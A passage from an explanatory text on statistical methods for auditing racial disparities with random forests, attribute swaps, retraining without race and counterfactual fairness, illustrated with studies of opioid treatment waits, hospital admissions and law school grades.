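The California subgroup consisted of people entering outpatient or long-term residential care who were not homeless. Their referrals came from a health provider outside addiction services, an employer or a community organisation. A fourth condition concerned the type of criminal justice referral, and records where this was unknown could meet it. The Maryland subgroup consisted of people who had been through treatment more than once before, were still using their main drug and received medication such as methadone. They were entering residential detox, short-term residential care or ordinary outpatient care.

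African Americans could wait less often overall and more often in these subgroups partly because the subgroups were small. California's included only 426 of the state's roughly 18,700 African American episodes. Excluding them lowers the share of African American episodes that involved a wait only from 12.8 to about 12.5 per cent. Maryland's subgroup held about 12 per cent of the state's African American episodes. Outside that subgroup, about 9 per cent of Maryland's African American episodes and 13 per cent of its White ones involved a wait.

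Some of the predicted differences favoured African Americans. In one leaf of the California tree, which held 5 per cent of the episodes, being African American lowered the predicted chance of waiting by 6.7 percentage points. This difference is larger than the 5.9 points in the highlighted subgroup, and the leaf covers more episodes. Kong and colleagues mention this leaf, but their conclusions focus on the subgroups where African Americans did worse.

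The overall rates also depend on where each group gets treatment. Suppose one clinic makes 7 per cent of its African American clients and 5 per cent of its White clients wait, and another makes 35 per cent of its African American clients and 30 per cent of its White clients wait. If 90 per cent of African American clients but only half of White clients use the first clinic, African American clients would wait less often overall (9.8 per cent against 17.5 per cent), even though they wait more often at each clinic.

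A similar effect appears in the national data. About 20 per cent of African American episodes and 32 per cent of White ones involved a wait. But Maryland, where waits were uncommon, accounted for about 42 per cent of the African American episodes and 15 per cent of the White ones. Leaving out Maryland narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to about 8. With the state and all other inputs held fixed, the forest's average difference outside Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey and Washington, D.C. was 0.48 points in the opposite direction, towards more waiting for African American episodes.

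The predicted differences in the table are smaller than the gaps in the recorded rates, which are 9.4 points in the California subgroup and 6.7 in the Maryland subgroup. The recorded gaps are between people who match on only four conditions, whereas the predicted differences are calculated with every other input held fixed. Forests also tend to shrink differences of this kind.

The cut-off for counting a wait may also matter. An earlier version of the study in *Proceedings of the Addiction Health Services Research (AHSR) 2020* (2020) covered only Maryland in 2015 and counted only waits of a week or more. *Factors affecting waiting times to enter opioid use disorder treatment* (Nkemjika, Oforeh and colleagues, 2024) used a similar cut-off on national discharge records from 2018. After controlling for other characteristics, it found that the odds of waiting more than a week were 1.26 times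 as high for White men as for Black men, and 1.68 times as high for White women as for Black women. It controlled for broad region instead of state, so some of the difference may reflect where people lived. Still, these results make it harder to read the California and Maryland subgroups as examples of a general African American disadvantage in waiting.

### Is the difference "only" due to race?

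Kong and colleagues describe the predicted difference as the extra chance of waiting "only because a client is African American instead of White". This is true of the forest's output, where race is the only input that changes, but it is true of the clinics only if no unrecorded cause of waiting differs between the groups. The researchers say the data lack two important causes, geographical barriers and the number of free treatment places.

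Differences in how many free places clinics have could alone produce a racial gap in waiting. In an invented example, a crowded clinic makes 40 per cent of its clients wait and a quieter one 10 per cent, whatever their race. If 60 per cent of African American clients and 25 per cent of White clients live near the crowded clinic and go there, and the rest go to the quieter one, then 28 per cent of African American clients and 17.5 per cent of White clients wait. A forest that has race but not the clinic among its inputs would attribute much of this gap to race, although neither clinic treats clients differently by race.

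Clinics differ in ways that the admission records miss. Guerrero, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Workforce Diversity and disparities in wait time and retention*, surveyed opioid treatment programmes and found that average waits varied with who owned the programme and the racial mix of its staff and clients. Their analysis of waits covered only 198 programmes and cannot show what caused the variation, but it gives reason to doubt that a person's state and type of service capture everything relevant about the clinic.

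A shortage of treatment places in African American neighbourhoods would still be a racial disparity, and a health department should want to know about it. The remedy would be to open more places, whereas bias among intake staff would call for changes to how clinics admit people. An official cannot tell from the difference in the forest's predictions which remedy is needed.

The swap also needs comparable people in both groups. The California subgroup had about 12 White episodes for every African American one. If the fifth of the data used for training was typical, the forest was trained on around 85 episodes from African Americans in this subgroup. Maryland's estimate is much better supported because its subgroup had about two White episodes for every African American one.

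The records also exclude anyone who never entered treatment. Suppose 500 White people and 500 African Americans seek help, and clinics make 100 from each group wait. If 10 of the White people and 30 of the African Americans give up while waiting, the records will show waits for 90 of 490 White clients (18 per cent) and 70 of 470 African American clients (15 per cent). African Americans would appear to wait less often because more of them had given up.

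Kong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect it to be small, because only 1.5 per cent of episodes had a wait of 31 days or more. That figure counts people who waited a long time and then entered treatment, so it is little help in estimating how many gave up. *Racial Disparities in Outpatient Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* reviews evidence that Black people are the least likely of any racial or ethnic group to start professional treatment, with access, insurance and mistrust of medical systems among the main barriers. These barriers could make the overall comparison look more favourable to African Americans than it should.

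### When a control is part of the disparity

The forest holds service setting and referral source fixed when race changes. This makes sense if these variables reflect the care a person needs. But if doctors refer White patients to clinics with openings and African American patients to clinics with waiting lists, the disparity arises through the referrals. Comparing only people with the same type of referral would then leave out part of the disparity.

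Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain why both too few and too many controls can mislead. Leaving out a legitimate reason for a decision can create the appearance of discrimination, while controlling for an unjustified requirement can hide real discrimination. Their example of the second error is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the job. Comparing people with the same education would have hidden some of the harm it caused.

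They solve this by controlling only for an estimate of what the decision should depend on. In 2.2 million police stops in New York, they estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon and compared people with similar chances. The racial gaps in searches were substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded characteristic.

A similar study of waiting times would compare people whose need for treatment was equally urgent. Admission records make this difficult because interviewers asked about things like recent drug use at admission, after any wait had ended, and the wait may have changed the answers. Someone who waited three weeks may have been using more or less heroin by then than when they first asked for help.

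The choice of controls also depends on what counts as a disparity. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* reports that the US Institute of Medicine excludes differences due to health status or clinical need. Under that definition, service setting is a reasonable control to the extent that it reflects need, as the choice between detox and outpatient care partly does. Referral source is harder to justify because it is a poor indicator of how ill a person is. The same paper describes research on emergency surgery in which controlling for the hospital substantially reduced the racial disparity. The researchers took this as a sign that hospitals were an important source of the disparity, not that the disparity was smaller than it had first appeared.

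One way to handle the disagreement is to report results with different controls, as Ross, Inose and colleagues (2024) did in *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* for 1,748 patients in trials of opioid treatment. They call the choice of controls a value judgement about which differences between groups are acceptable. By the fourth week, Black patients received 16.7 mg less methadone a day than White patients after adjustment for age and sex, and 13.8 mg less after further adjustment for withdrawal symptoms, mental illness and other drug use. Most of the gap remained even when they treated these differences as legitimate reasons for a lower dose.

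Kong and colleagues could have done the same by training a second forest without service setting and referral source. Instead, they held both fixed and recommended ensuring that people can get referrals to every type of service. That may be good policy, but their swap did not estimate its effect, because it never changed anyone's referral or service.

### Finding a subgroup and testing it

An analyst who searches enough subgroups will find some with large gaps by chance. If she measures the gap on the same records, the luck that made a subgroup stand out will also exaggerate its gap. Measuring the gap on a *held-out sample*, which is not used in the search, avoids this problem because the same luck is unlikely to recur.

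Foster and colleagues measured the size of this error in simulated trials of 1,000 patients. In one set of trials, about a quarter of the patients benefited more from the treatment than the rest. One version of virtual twins found subgroups whose true extra benefit averaged 7.0 points, but it appeared to be 16.4 points in the data used to find them. Another set was designed so that no patients benefited more than others, and there the apparent extra benefit was 12.4 points, while the true figure was about 1. A correction based on repeated resampling reduced the two estimates to 7.2 and 3.6 points. In a real trial of 1,019 patients, the same correction reduced an apparent extra benefit of 17.9 points to 4.7, about the size of its standard error.

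The second step will also find subgroups when none exist. In *A permutation procedure to detect heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized clinical trials*, Wolf, Koopmeiners and Vock simulated trials in which a treatment had the same effect on everyone. With standard settings, virtual twins still divided the patients into subgroups in 99 to 100 per cent of these trials. The researchers propose shuffling the treatment labels many times to see how readily the second step finds subgroups by chance, then making the real analysis strict enough to rule out most of these chance findings. Without a check like this, the branches in Kong's trees are not evidence that the racial gap varies between subgroups.

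As a precaution, Kong and colleagues trained the forest on one fifth of the data and built the tree on the other four fifths. They fitted the tree to the forest's predictions for those records rather than the actual waits, so the actual waits could have served as a fair test. But they tested the subgroups on all of each state's episodes, including those used to train the forest.

If the two groups in the California subgroup had the same underlying rate, a gap as large as the recorded one would arise by chance about three times in a million. Because the tree has eight leaves, Kong and colleagues required a probability below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. This correction covers the leaves of the finished tree, but not the many other ways the software could have divided the records.

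Reusing the training data probably does not explain the California result. Even if the training fifth happened to have a gap of 20 points, the other four fifths would need a gap of about 6.7 points for the whole subgroup to have a gap of 9.4, and 6.7 would still pass the researchers' threshold. Chance is an even less likely explanation in Maryland, where the subgroup is about four times as large. Repeated admissions weaken both results somewhat, because the test treats every episode as if it came from a different person.

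Testing the same subgroups on 2018 admissions would have been a stronger check, since it would also show whether the gaps lasted. But new data guard only against chance findings. If African Americans in these subgroups lived near crowded clinics in both 2017 and 2018, the gap would appear again and its cause would be no clearer.

### Completing treatment and staying on medication

Baird, Cheng and Xia (2022), in *Use of machine learning to examine disparities in completion of substance*, used virtual twins to study who completes treatment for addiction to any substance. They analysed 649,479 discharges from 2017 to 2019, only 13.3 per cent of the records for those years. Their swap compared White non-Hispanic people with everyone else. This put Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people in one group, so a disadvantage for some could cancel out an advantage for others.

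Being White and non-Hispanic raised the predicted chance of completion by 2.7 percentage points in long-term residential care, which accounted for 9 per cent of the sample. In the other sizeable subgroups, the difference was less than 1 point. Having no mental health disorder alongside the addiction made a larger difference, of up to 10 points. As with waiting, Black patients had the better overall rate, completing treatment in 36.5 per cent of discharges, compared with 32.6 per cent for White patients, including Hispanic ones.

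The result also depended on which discharges counted as failure to complete treatment. The main analysis included transfers to another programme, which made up 29 per cent of all discharges. Baird and colleagues repeated the analysis without transfers, deaths, imprisonments and other outside events. In a subgroup containing 49 per cent of the remaining sample, being White and non-Hispanic now lowered the chance of completion by 1.1 percentage points. They conclude that racial disparities persist in favour of White patients, but their results support this mainly for long-term residential care.

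These data also leave out people who never entered treatment. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) discusses a condition called *subset ignorability* for studies in which people must pass one stage to reach the next. Here it would require that, among people who entered treatment and have the same recorded characteristics, race be unrelated to each person's chance of completing it if treated as a member of either group. If African Americans face more obstacles to entry, those who get in may be unusually determined, and their completion rate would then understate any disadvantage they face during treatment.

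A more recent study, *Subgroup identification of disparities in buprenorphine discontinuation in opioid-use disorder* (Zhang, Jaimes-Buitron and colleagues, 2026), used the method to find out who stops taking buprenorphine, a medication for opioid addiction, within 180 days. It analysed 303,528 treatment episodes from insurance claims, using boosted trees for the first step. The claims did not record race, so the researchers swapped sex, age, insurance, region, mental health status and the social vulnerability of the person's area. Among people aged 45 to 85 with recent outpatient visits who lived outside the Midwest, private insurance raised the predicted risk of stopping by 7.8 points. The researchers acknowledge having no formal measure of uncertainty for these differences.

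They also held fixed the share of the first 90 days for which the patient had medication. This share improved the predictions considerably, but it overlaps with the outcome. Someone whose treatment lasted 30 days has a share of one third and, by definition, stopped before day 180. About 57 per cent of all episodes ended within 90 days and 71 per cent within 180, so four fifths of the episodes that ended by day 180 did so in the period the share covers. If one type of insurance makes people more likely to stop in the first month, the swap will miss most of that effect.

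## Two experiments on how forests misstate the effect of an attribute

An attribute swap on a stand-in forest can misstate the attribute's effect even when the records contain every relevant cause of the decisions. The study of waits for opioid treatment could not expose this error because nobody knows how much race affected those waits. To measure the error, researchers need data for which they know the true effect, either from a randomised experiment, where the difference between the groups' averages gives the average effect, or from a simulation whose formula they wrote.

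### A forest that missed a known effect

Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, reanalysed an experiment on prejudice against transgender people in Miami. Canvassers talked with one group of voters about this prejudice for ten minutes and with the other group about recycling. Surveys measured the voters' attitudes before and after. The final sample had 501 people, with 26 characteristics recorded for each beforehand, including age, ethnicity and political opinions. On a scale from about −2.3 to 2, the conversations about prejudice raised tolerance by an average of 0.22, three times the standard error.

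Künzel and colleagues trained a single forest to predict tolerance, with the conversation as an input. They then did the equivalent of an attribute swap, changing only whether each person had had the conversation. The average difference in predictions was much lower than 0.22, and almost none of the individual estimates differed significantly from zero.

To find out why, they grew a forest of 100,000 trees and checked how often the trees split on the conversation. The trees very rarely did, and each tree without such a split contributed a difference of zero to the forest's average.

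The conversation was a much weaker predictor of tolerance than the earlier characteristics. In the recycling group, those characteristics explained 77 per cent of the variation in tolerance. The conversation's effect of 0.22 in half of the sample is large by the standards of persuasion research, but it explains only about 1 per cent of the variation.

### Why trees rarely test a weak input

Suppose there are 30 inputs, including ethnicity, and the software considers a random five at each split. The chance that it leaves out ethnicity at any one split is 5/6, so the chance that it never considers ethnicity on a path of six splits is (5/6)^6 ≈ 0.33.

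Even when ethnicity is one of the five inputs considered at a split, the split uses it only if it separates the labels better than the other four. Suppose ten of the other 29 inputs always separate the labels better than ethnicity does, and the rest never do. The chance that a given split uses ethnicity is then 0.027, because the five must include ethnicity and none of those ten. About 85 per cent of six-split paths would contain no test of ethnicity. If loan officers had cut minority applicants' chances of approval by 10 points, and the other 15 per cent of paths reflected the full penalty, the forest's swap difference would be 1.5 points.

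Real trees are less extreme, because a strong predictor is less useful for later splits once a tree has split on it. Deeper trees also have more splits where ethnicity could be chosen. But trying more inputs per split would not necessarily make ethnicity more likely to be chosen. If the software tried all 30 inputs at every split, ethnicity would always be compared with ten stronger predictors.

Proxies such as postcode make splits on ethnicity even rarer. Suppose caseworkers approve 60 per cent of majority applicants and 50 per cent of minority applicants, wherever they live. The groups are the same size, and 90 per cent of the minority but 10 per cent of the majority live in the north of the city. Approval rates are then 51 per cent in the north and 59 per cent in the south, so a tree that splits on postcode captures 8 points of the 10-point gap between the groups without testing ethnicity.

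The tree could still split on ethnicity lower down and capture the full 10-point gap within each area. But each area has few people from one of the groups, so the split would reduce squared error only 36 per cent as much as it would have at the top, which makes the tree more likely to split on another input.

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, calculated how much an input's coefficient in a simple linear model shrinks when a second input is closely correlated with it. The coefficient is the change in the prediction when that input alone rises by one unit. If two inputs each have a correlation of *t* with the outcome and *c* with each other, the best prediction gives each a coefficient of *t* / (1 + *c*). Raising *c* from 0 to 0.9 cuts each coefficient by almost half, although each input on its own predicts the outcome as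 well as before.

That reduction is not an error, because part of each input's association with the outcome now comes from the other input. In the postcode example, however, the tree wrongly attributed most of ethnicity's effect to postcode, since only ethnicity affected the decisions.

### What a near-zero difference means

If a deployed forest never splits on ethnicity, a swap difference of zero is correct, regardless of why no tree splits on it.

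When a forest stands in for the people whose decisions it was trained on, the same zero is weak evidence about those people. An analyst who relied on the canvassing forest would have concluded that the conversations did little, although comparing two averages from the same data showed a clear effect. A forest trained on caseworkers' decisions could hide discrimination in the same way. The virtual-twins study of opioid treatment may have missed discrimination for this reason, because its forest could also split on strong predictors such as the state.

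Forests do not always shrink the effect towards zero. Künzel and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on voter turnout in Michigan, in which 38,218 people received a letter threatening to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and 191,243 received nothing. The letter raised turnout by about 8 percentage points. A single forest gave almost the same individual estimates as a pair of forests trained separately on the two groups, with a correlation of 0.99. There were only seven characteristics, and they predicted the outcome less strongly than in Miami. In an artificial example where the treatment was highly predictive, 97.5 per cent of the trees split on it first.

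An analyst can estimate the shrinkage in her own data by simulating decisions with an effect of known size. She trains a model without ethnicity, uses it to give each applicant a chance of approval, and subtracts 10 percentage points from the chances of minority applicants. She then draws simulated decisions from those chances, trains the usual forest on them and runs the swap. If the swap recovers only 4 of the 10 points, a swap difference of 2 points on the real decisions could reflect a true gap of about 5. The simulation keeps the real correlations between ethnicity and its proxies, so the estimate includes the shrinkage those proxies cause.

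### Separate forests for each group

An analyst can force the model to account for ethnicity by training a separate forest on each group's records, scoring everyone with both forests, and subtracting one score from the other. This amounts to making every tree split on the group first. In the canvassing data, separate forests produced a much higher average effect than the single forest. They also produced the widest spread of individual estimates, though some of that spread was probably spurious.

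Forests trained separately on each group can show differences that do not exist, because they make different errors. Suppose caseworkers apply the same rule to everybody, approving 30 per cent of applicants with low incomes and 70 per cent of those with high incomes. The majority forest has enough records to learn both rates. The minority forest has few, so its leaves mix low and high incomes, and it predicts 40 and 60 per cent. Subtracting the minority forest's prediction from the majority forest's gives −10 points for low incomes and +10 for high incomes. An auditor would wrongly report that caseworkers favour poor minority applicants and penalise richer ones.

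The problem can arise even when the forests are fitted carefully. Pryce, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects*, point out that each model is fitted to predict its own group's outcomes as well as possible, which need not give the best estimate of the difference between them. In the caseworker example, larger leaves may well be the right choice for the minority forest because it has so few records.

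*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes the choice similarly. A single model can make little or no use of the treatment, while separate models add unnecessary variance, particularly when the groups differ in size. Ethnic groups nearly always do, and having more than two of them leaves even fewer records for each. If 10,000 records include 8,000 from the majority and 400 from each of five minorities, each minority forest must learn the whole decision rule from 400 cases.

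Recent comparisons show no clear winner. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) used boosted trees to estimate how a marketing campaign affected visits by 13.98 million customers. A single model's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0223, compared with 0.0267 for separate models. It also ranked customers slightly better by how much the campaign influenced them. The 20 per cent it ranked highest accounted for 77.7 per cent of the campaign's total effect, compared with 75.1 per cent for separate models.

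This test suits a marketer deciding whom to contact better than an auditor, who needs the size of the difference, because halving every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged. The average effects were close, at 0.0070 for the single model and 0.0074 for the separate ones. But Singh had only 12 customer characteristics and a very large sample, which favour a single model.

In *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Liang, van der Laan and Alaa (2026) compared neural networks on benchmark data with known effects. On data based on 747 premature infants, completely separate networks had a typical error of 1.07 on new cases, compared with 0.93 for networks that shared their early layers. On a second benchmark, sharing also reduced the error, from 2.19 to 1.77. In further simulations, even partly shared networks did worse than a rival method when only 20 per cent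 of cases were in the treated group.

Künzel and colleagues devised that rival, the X-learner, for groups of unequal size. It uses each group's model to predict the outcome that people in the other group would have had, compares this with their observed outcome to estimate each person's effect, and trains a further model on those effects. In the canvassing data, its average estimate was close to the experimental result, and its estimates were less spread out than those from separate forests. Künzel and colleagues recommend it unless the analyst strongly believes that the effect is mostly zero, in which case a single forest does better.

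Another option is a Bayesian causal forest, which uses one set of trees for the general level of the outcome and another for the effect, so strong predictors cannot crowd out the attribute. In *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*, Aguilar, Klippert and colleagues (2026) propose a version that limits how much each tree in the second set can vary. In simulations, it found fewer spurious differences than the standard version when the effect varied in only a few regions.

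When auditing past decisions, it is sensible to run both a single forest and separate forests and publish both results. If the results agree closely, as they do in the Michigan data, either kind of error is less likely. If the single forest finds no differences but the separate forests find large ones that change direction from one subgroup to the next, the data probably cannot settle the question.

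### Correlated inputs and empty regions

Forests can also go wrong when inputs are closely related. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome from ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise

They generated 50 data sets of 2,000 cases and trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on each. To measure an input's importance, they shuffled its column and recorded how much the predictions worsened. Because they had chosen the coefficients, they knew the correct ranking: the first five inputs tie, and x9 and x10 rank above them.

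When all ten inputs were independent, the three models ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the formula. The forest and the neural network now ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly.

This is consistent with the formula from Gregorutti and colleagues, in which correlation makes an input less important, because the two analyses hold different quantities constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each input's correlation with the outcome, so the coefficients fall as the inputs become more alike. Hooker and Mentch fix the coefficients, so the true importance stays the same and the increase is the model's error.

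A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. Hooker and Mentch generated 200 cases with two inputs, again with a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome that depended only on x1. Nearly all the cases lay in a band where the inputs were both low, both middling or both high. The forest's predictions correctly followed x1 within this band, but outside it they also changed with x2, which had no effect on the outcome.

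If both inputs are 0.9, the outcome is about 0.9. Suppose x2 is then changed to 0.1. No training case has a high x1 and a low x2, so although every tree has a leaf that covers this combination, the training cases in that leaf are far from it. In some trees, those cases have high values of both inputs and outcomes near 0.9, while in others they have low values of both and outcomes near 0.1. If a quarter of the trees are of the second kind, the forest predicts 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The change in x2 appears to lower the outcome by 0.20, when the true effect is zero.

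### From shuffling a column to setting it to one value

Hooker and Mentch extend their warning to partial dependence plots and individual curves, which, like an audit, set one column to a chosen value and leave related columns unchanged. In their example, a model includes sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Shuffling an input measures how much accuracy is lost, so bad predictions in regions with no training data usually make the input look more important. A swap difference can be positive or negative, and predictions based on distant cases can raise or lower it. The simulation therefore gives no reason to expect audits to exaggerate discrimination.

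Changing an attribute with two categories can still produce combinations that nobody has, even though the attribute has no distant values. Suppose an agency's records show that it approves 70 per cent of White applicants, none of whom needs an interpreter. It approves 65 per cent of minority applicants who don't need an interpreter and 50 per cent of those who do. An auditor takes a minority applicant who needs an interpreter and changes the ethnicity to White.

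Some trees split first on whether the applicant had an interpreter. The leaf for people with interpreters contains only minority applicants, so the tree cannot split on ethnicity there, and the swap changes nothing. Other trees split on ethnicity first. Their White branch contains nobody with an interpreter, so the altered record gets the ordinary White rate, and its prediction rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If half of the trees are of each kind, the swap difference is 10 points. That number comes from the mix of trees, since the records contain no evidence about how the agency would treat a White applicant who needed an interpreter.

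For a deployed forest, the 10-point figure still correctly describes how the model would treat such a record, though perhaps no such applicant will ever appear. Rotterdam's edited records of people over 60 with young children had the same limitation. For a stand-in forest, the figure is useless as an estimate of how officials behave.

Confidence intervals may not show that an estimate is unreliable. Künzel and colleagues used the Michigan data to simulate a case in which nobody aged 30 to 40 received the letter. They trained models on 50,000 people and calculated 95 per cent intervals for the letter's effect. The intervals for the 30-to-40 group were narrower than for other ages and missed the true effect much more often. They should have been very wide, because the data contained nothing about how the letter affected that group. The method resampled the data many times and based the intervals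 on how much the estimates varied, which is little when the models fill a gap in the data the same way each time.

### Checking for comparable people

The basic check is to train another model to predict ethnicity from the remaining inputs. If it gives an applicant a 98 per cent chance of belonging to the minority, only about 2 in 100 people with similar records belong to the majority, so the swap difference for that applicant is based on very few cases. The analyst can set a threshold for the chance of belonging to the other group, such as 5 per cent, and report results separately for people above and below it. Acharki, Lugo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects*, require overlap for every group when there are more than two, so an audit with six ethnic categories needs this check for each category it compares.

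Forests allow a more direct check. A forest's score is a weighted average of the training outcomes in the leaves that a record reaches, so the analyst can list the people behind any score. For the altered record in the interpreter example, the list would contain minority applicants with interpreters and White applicants without them. The analyst would see that nobody on the list matched the altered record.

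Leaving out people who have no counterparts makes the remaining estimates more reliable, but it changes whom the audit covers. Those left out may be recent migrants or residents of highly segregated districts, who could face the worst treatment. The analyst should report how many people were excluded and what those people had in common.

Adding inputs tends to reduce overlap, because together the inputs predict ethnicity better. An analyst who adds postcode, first language and country of schooling to rule out innocent explanations may end up with hardly any comparable people.

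Some researchers avoid impossible records by restricting how they change the column. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer three such methods and report that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One general approach, which Hooker and Mentch also discuss, is to draw the new value from those of people with similar records. This is useful for ranking inputs by importance but is a poor substitute for a swap. For the applicant with a 98 per cent chance of belonging to the minority, the draw would leave ethnicity unchanged 98 times out of 100, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about the effect of changing it.

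### Retraining without the attribute

Hooker and Mentch also recommend deleting an input, training a new model and comparing the two. Both models then score only real records, which avoids impossible combinations of inputs. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled its column without retraining, but unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled column, presumably because other inputs, such as the season, could take its place. Shuffling an input before retraining makes it useless, as deleting it would, but keeps the number of inputs the same, so the two forests remain comparable.

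In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) applied the retraining approach to race. They used data from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Their neural networks used age, sex, vital signs, urgency, means of arrival and main complaint to predict whether the hospital would admit a patient. One version also used race. They trained each version 50 times, matching the starting weights and the order of the data, so that random variation in training would not look like an effect of race.

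For each patient, they then subtracted the predicted chance of admission without race from the chance with race. They repeated this after duplicating records at random until all five groups were the same size. The table gives the average changes in percentage points. Sensitivity is the share of admitted patients whom the model predicted would be admitted, and the sensitivity figures come from the original data.

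| Group | Share admitted | Change, original data | Change, equal-sized groups | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 | +3.2 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 | −1.5 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 | −3.0 | 48.9% | 38.9% |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 | +0.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 | +0.2 | 58.4% | 55.2% |

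The study's abstract reports the changes for equal-sized groups next to effect sizes from the original data, so the figures are easy to misread. It describes several of those effect sizes as large, but they imply a standard deviation of only 2 to 4 percentage points, and emergency department patients must differ in their chances of admission by far more than that. "Large" is better read here as meaning that the shifts were consistent, not that they were big.

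Overall accuracy was 76.75 per cent with or without race as a predictor. But of the 7,113 Black patients in the validation data whom the hospital had admitted, the model with race failed to predict admission for about 730 more than the model without it. It also wrongly predicted admission for about 770 fewer of the Black patients who went home, which is why accuracy hardly changed. If a hospital used the predictions to reserve beds, the missed admissions could mean longer waits for Black patients.

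### Why retraining and swapping give different numbers

Retraining compares a patient's score with what a model would predict without knowing the patient's race. That model can still learn how often the hospital admits people with similar records, whatever their race. If both models fit well, its prediction is the average of the race-specific predictions, weighted by each group's share of those similar people. With two groups, this gives a simple relationship for a minority patient:

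change from adding race = −(majority share among similar people) × swap difference

Suppose changing a minority patient's race to the majority value would raise the score by 10 points. If 80 per cent of people with similar records belong to the majority, adding race to the model's inputs lowers the minority patient's score by 8 points and raises a similar majority patient's score by 2. If only 10 per cent belong to the majority, adding race lowers the minority patient's score by 1 point and raises the majority patient's by 9. The model relies on race equally in both cases. When the other inputs nearly determine a patient's race, comparing the model with one retrained without race can therefore make a heavily used attribute look irrelevant.

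This also explains why equalising the groups changed the results in Boston. White patients made up 58.5 per cent of the original visits, so the model without race made predictions close to the White admission pattern. Once each group made up a fifth of the records, its predictions moved away from that pattern. The change for White patients grew from 1.9 to 3.2 points, and the change for Black patients shrank from −3.1 to −1.5. The gap between the two changes fell only slightly, from 5.0 points to 4.7. If the other inputs are only weakly related to race, changing a Black patient's entry to White would raise the predicted chance of admission by roughly the size of that gap.

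Licoppe and colleagues did not run that swap, but they shuffled the race entries among the equal-sized groups before scoring. When they averaged the results by patients' actual race, the changes fell to between −0.3 and +0.8 points. The shifts therefore came from the race entry, not from other differences between the groups.

Retraining without race is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to remove race from a model, because it shows what the replacement model would predict. Swapping the race value tests how much the present model relies on race. Neither test can establish that doctors admitted Black patients less often because of their race. Licoppe and colleagues say that the associations they report are not causal, and the records lack much of what affects admission, such as housing, income and whether a patient refused to stay. Both tests also leave the urgency rating unchanged,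 although the nurse who assigned it could see the patient, whose race could have influenced the rating.

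## Law school grades: letting the other predictors change too

Unlike an attribute swap, a full counterfactual lets predictors affected by the protected attribute, such as income and exam marks, change along with it. Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey gives each student's race, sex, undergraduate grades, first-year law school grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. A school could use the other entries to predict an applicant's first-year grade. If discrimination has lowered Black applicants' LSAT scores, an auditor who changes only the race entry will miss the part of the disadvantage that comes through the exam.

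### Infer, change, recompute

The method has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl's work. It needs a causal graph and an equation for each downstream predictor. Suppose a lender's score is twice a person's income in thousands of pounds, minus 3 for members of a minority. Suppose too that income equals earning power, except that membership lowers it by 8. A member who earns 30 scores 2 × 30 − 3 = 57.

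1. Infer the person's unobserved traits from the record. A member who earns 30 must have an earning power of 38.
2. Change the attribute. She is no longer a member, but her earning power is still 38.
3. Recompute the downstream predictors and score the result. Her income becomes 38 and her score 2 × 38 = 76.

The full counterfactual raises her score by 19 points. An attribute swap, which leaves her income at 30, raises it by 3 points, from 57 to 60. The other 16 points come from the change in income. In real data, a person's record rarely determines the unobserved trait this exactly, so Kusner and colleagues draw many plausible values for each person and average the resulting predictions.

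The 3 points are the direct effect, and the 19 points are the total effect. An auditor who accepts income as a fair basis for lending would report 3 points, while one who wants to know how much belonging to the minority has disadvantaged this applicant would report 19.

### Four ways to predict a first-year grade

Kusner and colleagues compared four models of the first-year grade. One used every input, another left out race and sex, and the other two were meant to be counterfactually fair. For those two, they could not rely only on inputs that race and sex do not affect, because they believed race and sex affected both undergraduate grades and LSAT scores.

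They therefore assumed that each student has an unrecorded trait, which they called knowledge. In their causal model, race and sex do not affect knowledge, but all three affect undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. The third model estimates each student's knowledge and predicts the first-year grade from that alone. The fourth predicts undergraduate grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, subtracts those predictions from the actual figures, and uses only the remainders. A student who scores 4 points more on the LSAT than predicted for her race and sex gets a remainder of +4, however high or low the prediction was.

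| Inputs to the model | Typical error in the predicted grade |
|---|---|
| Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Remainders | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

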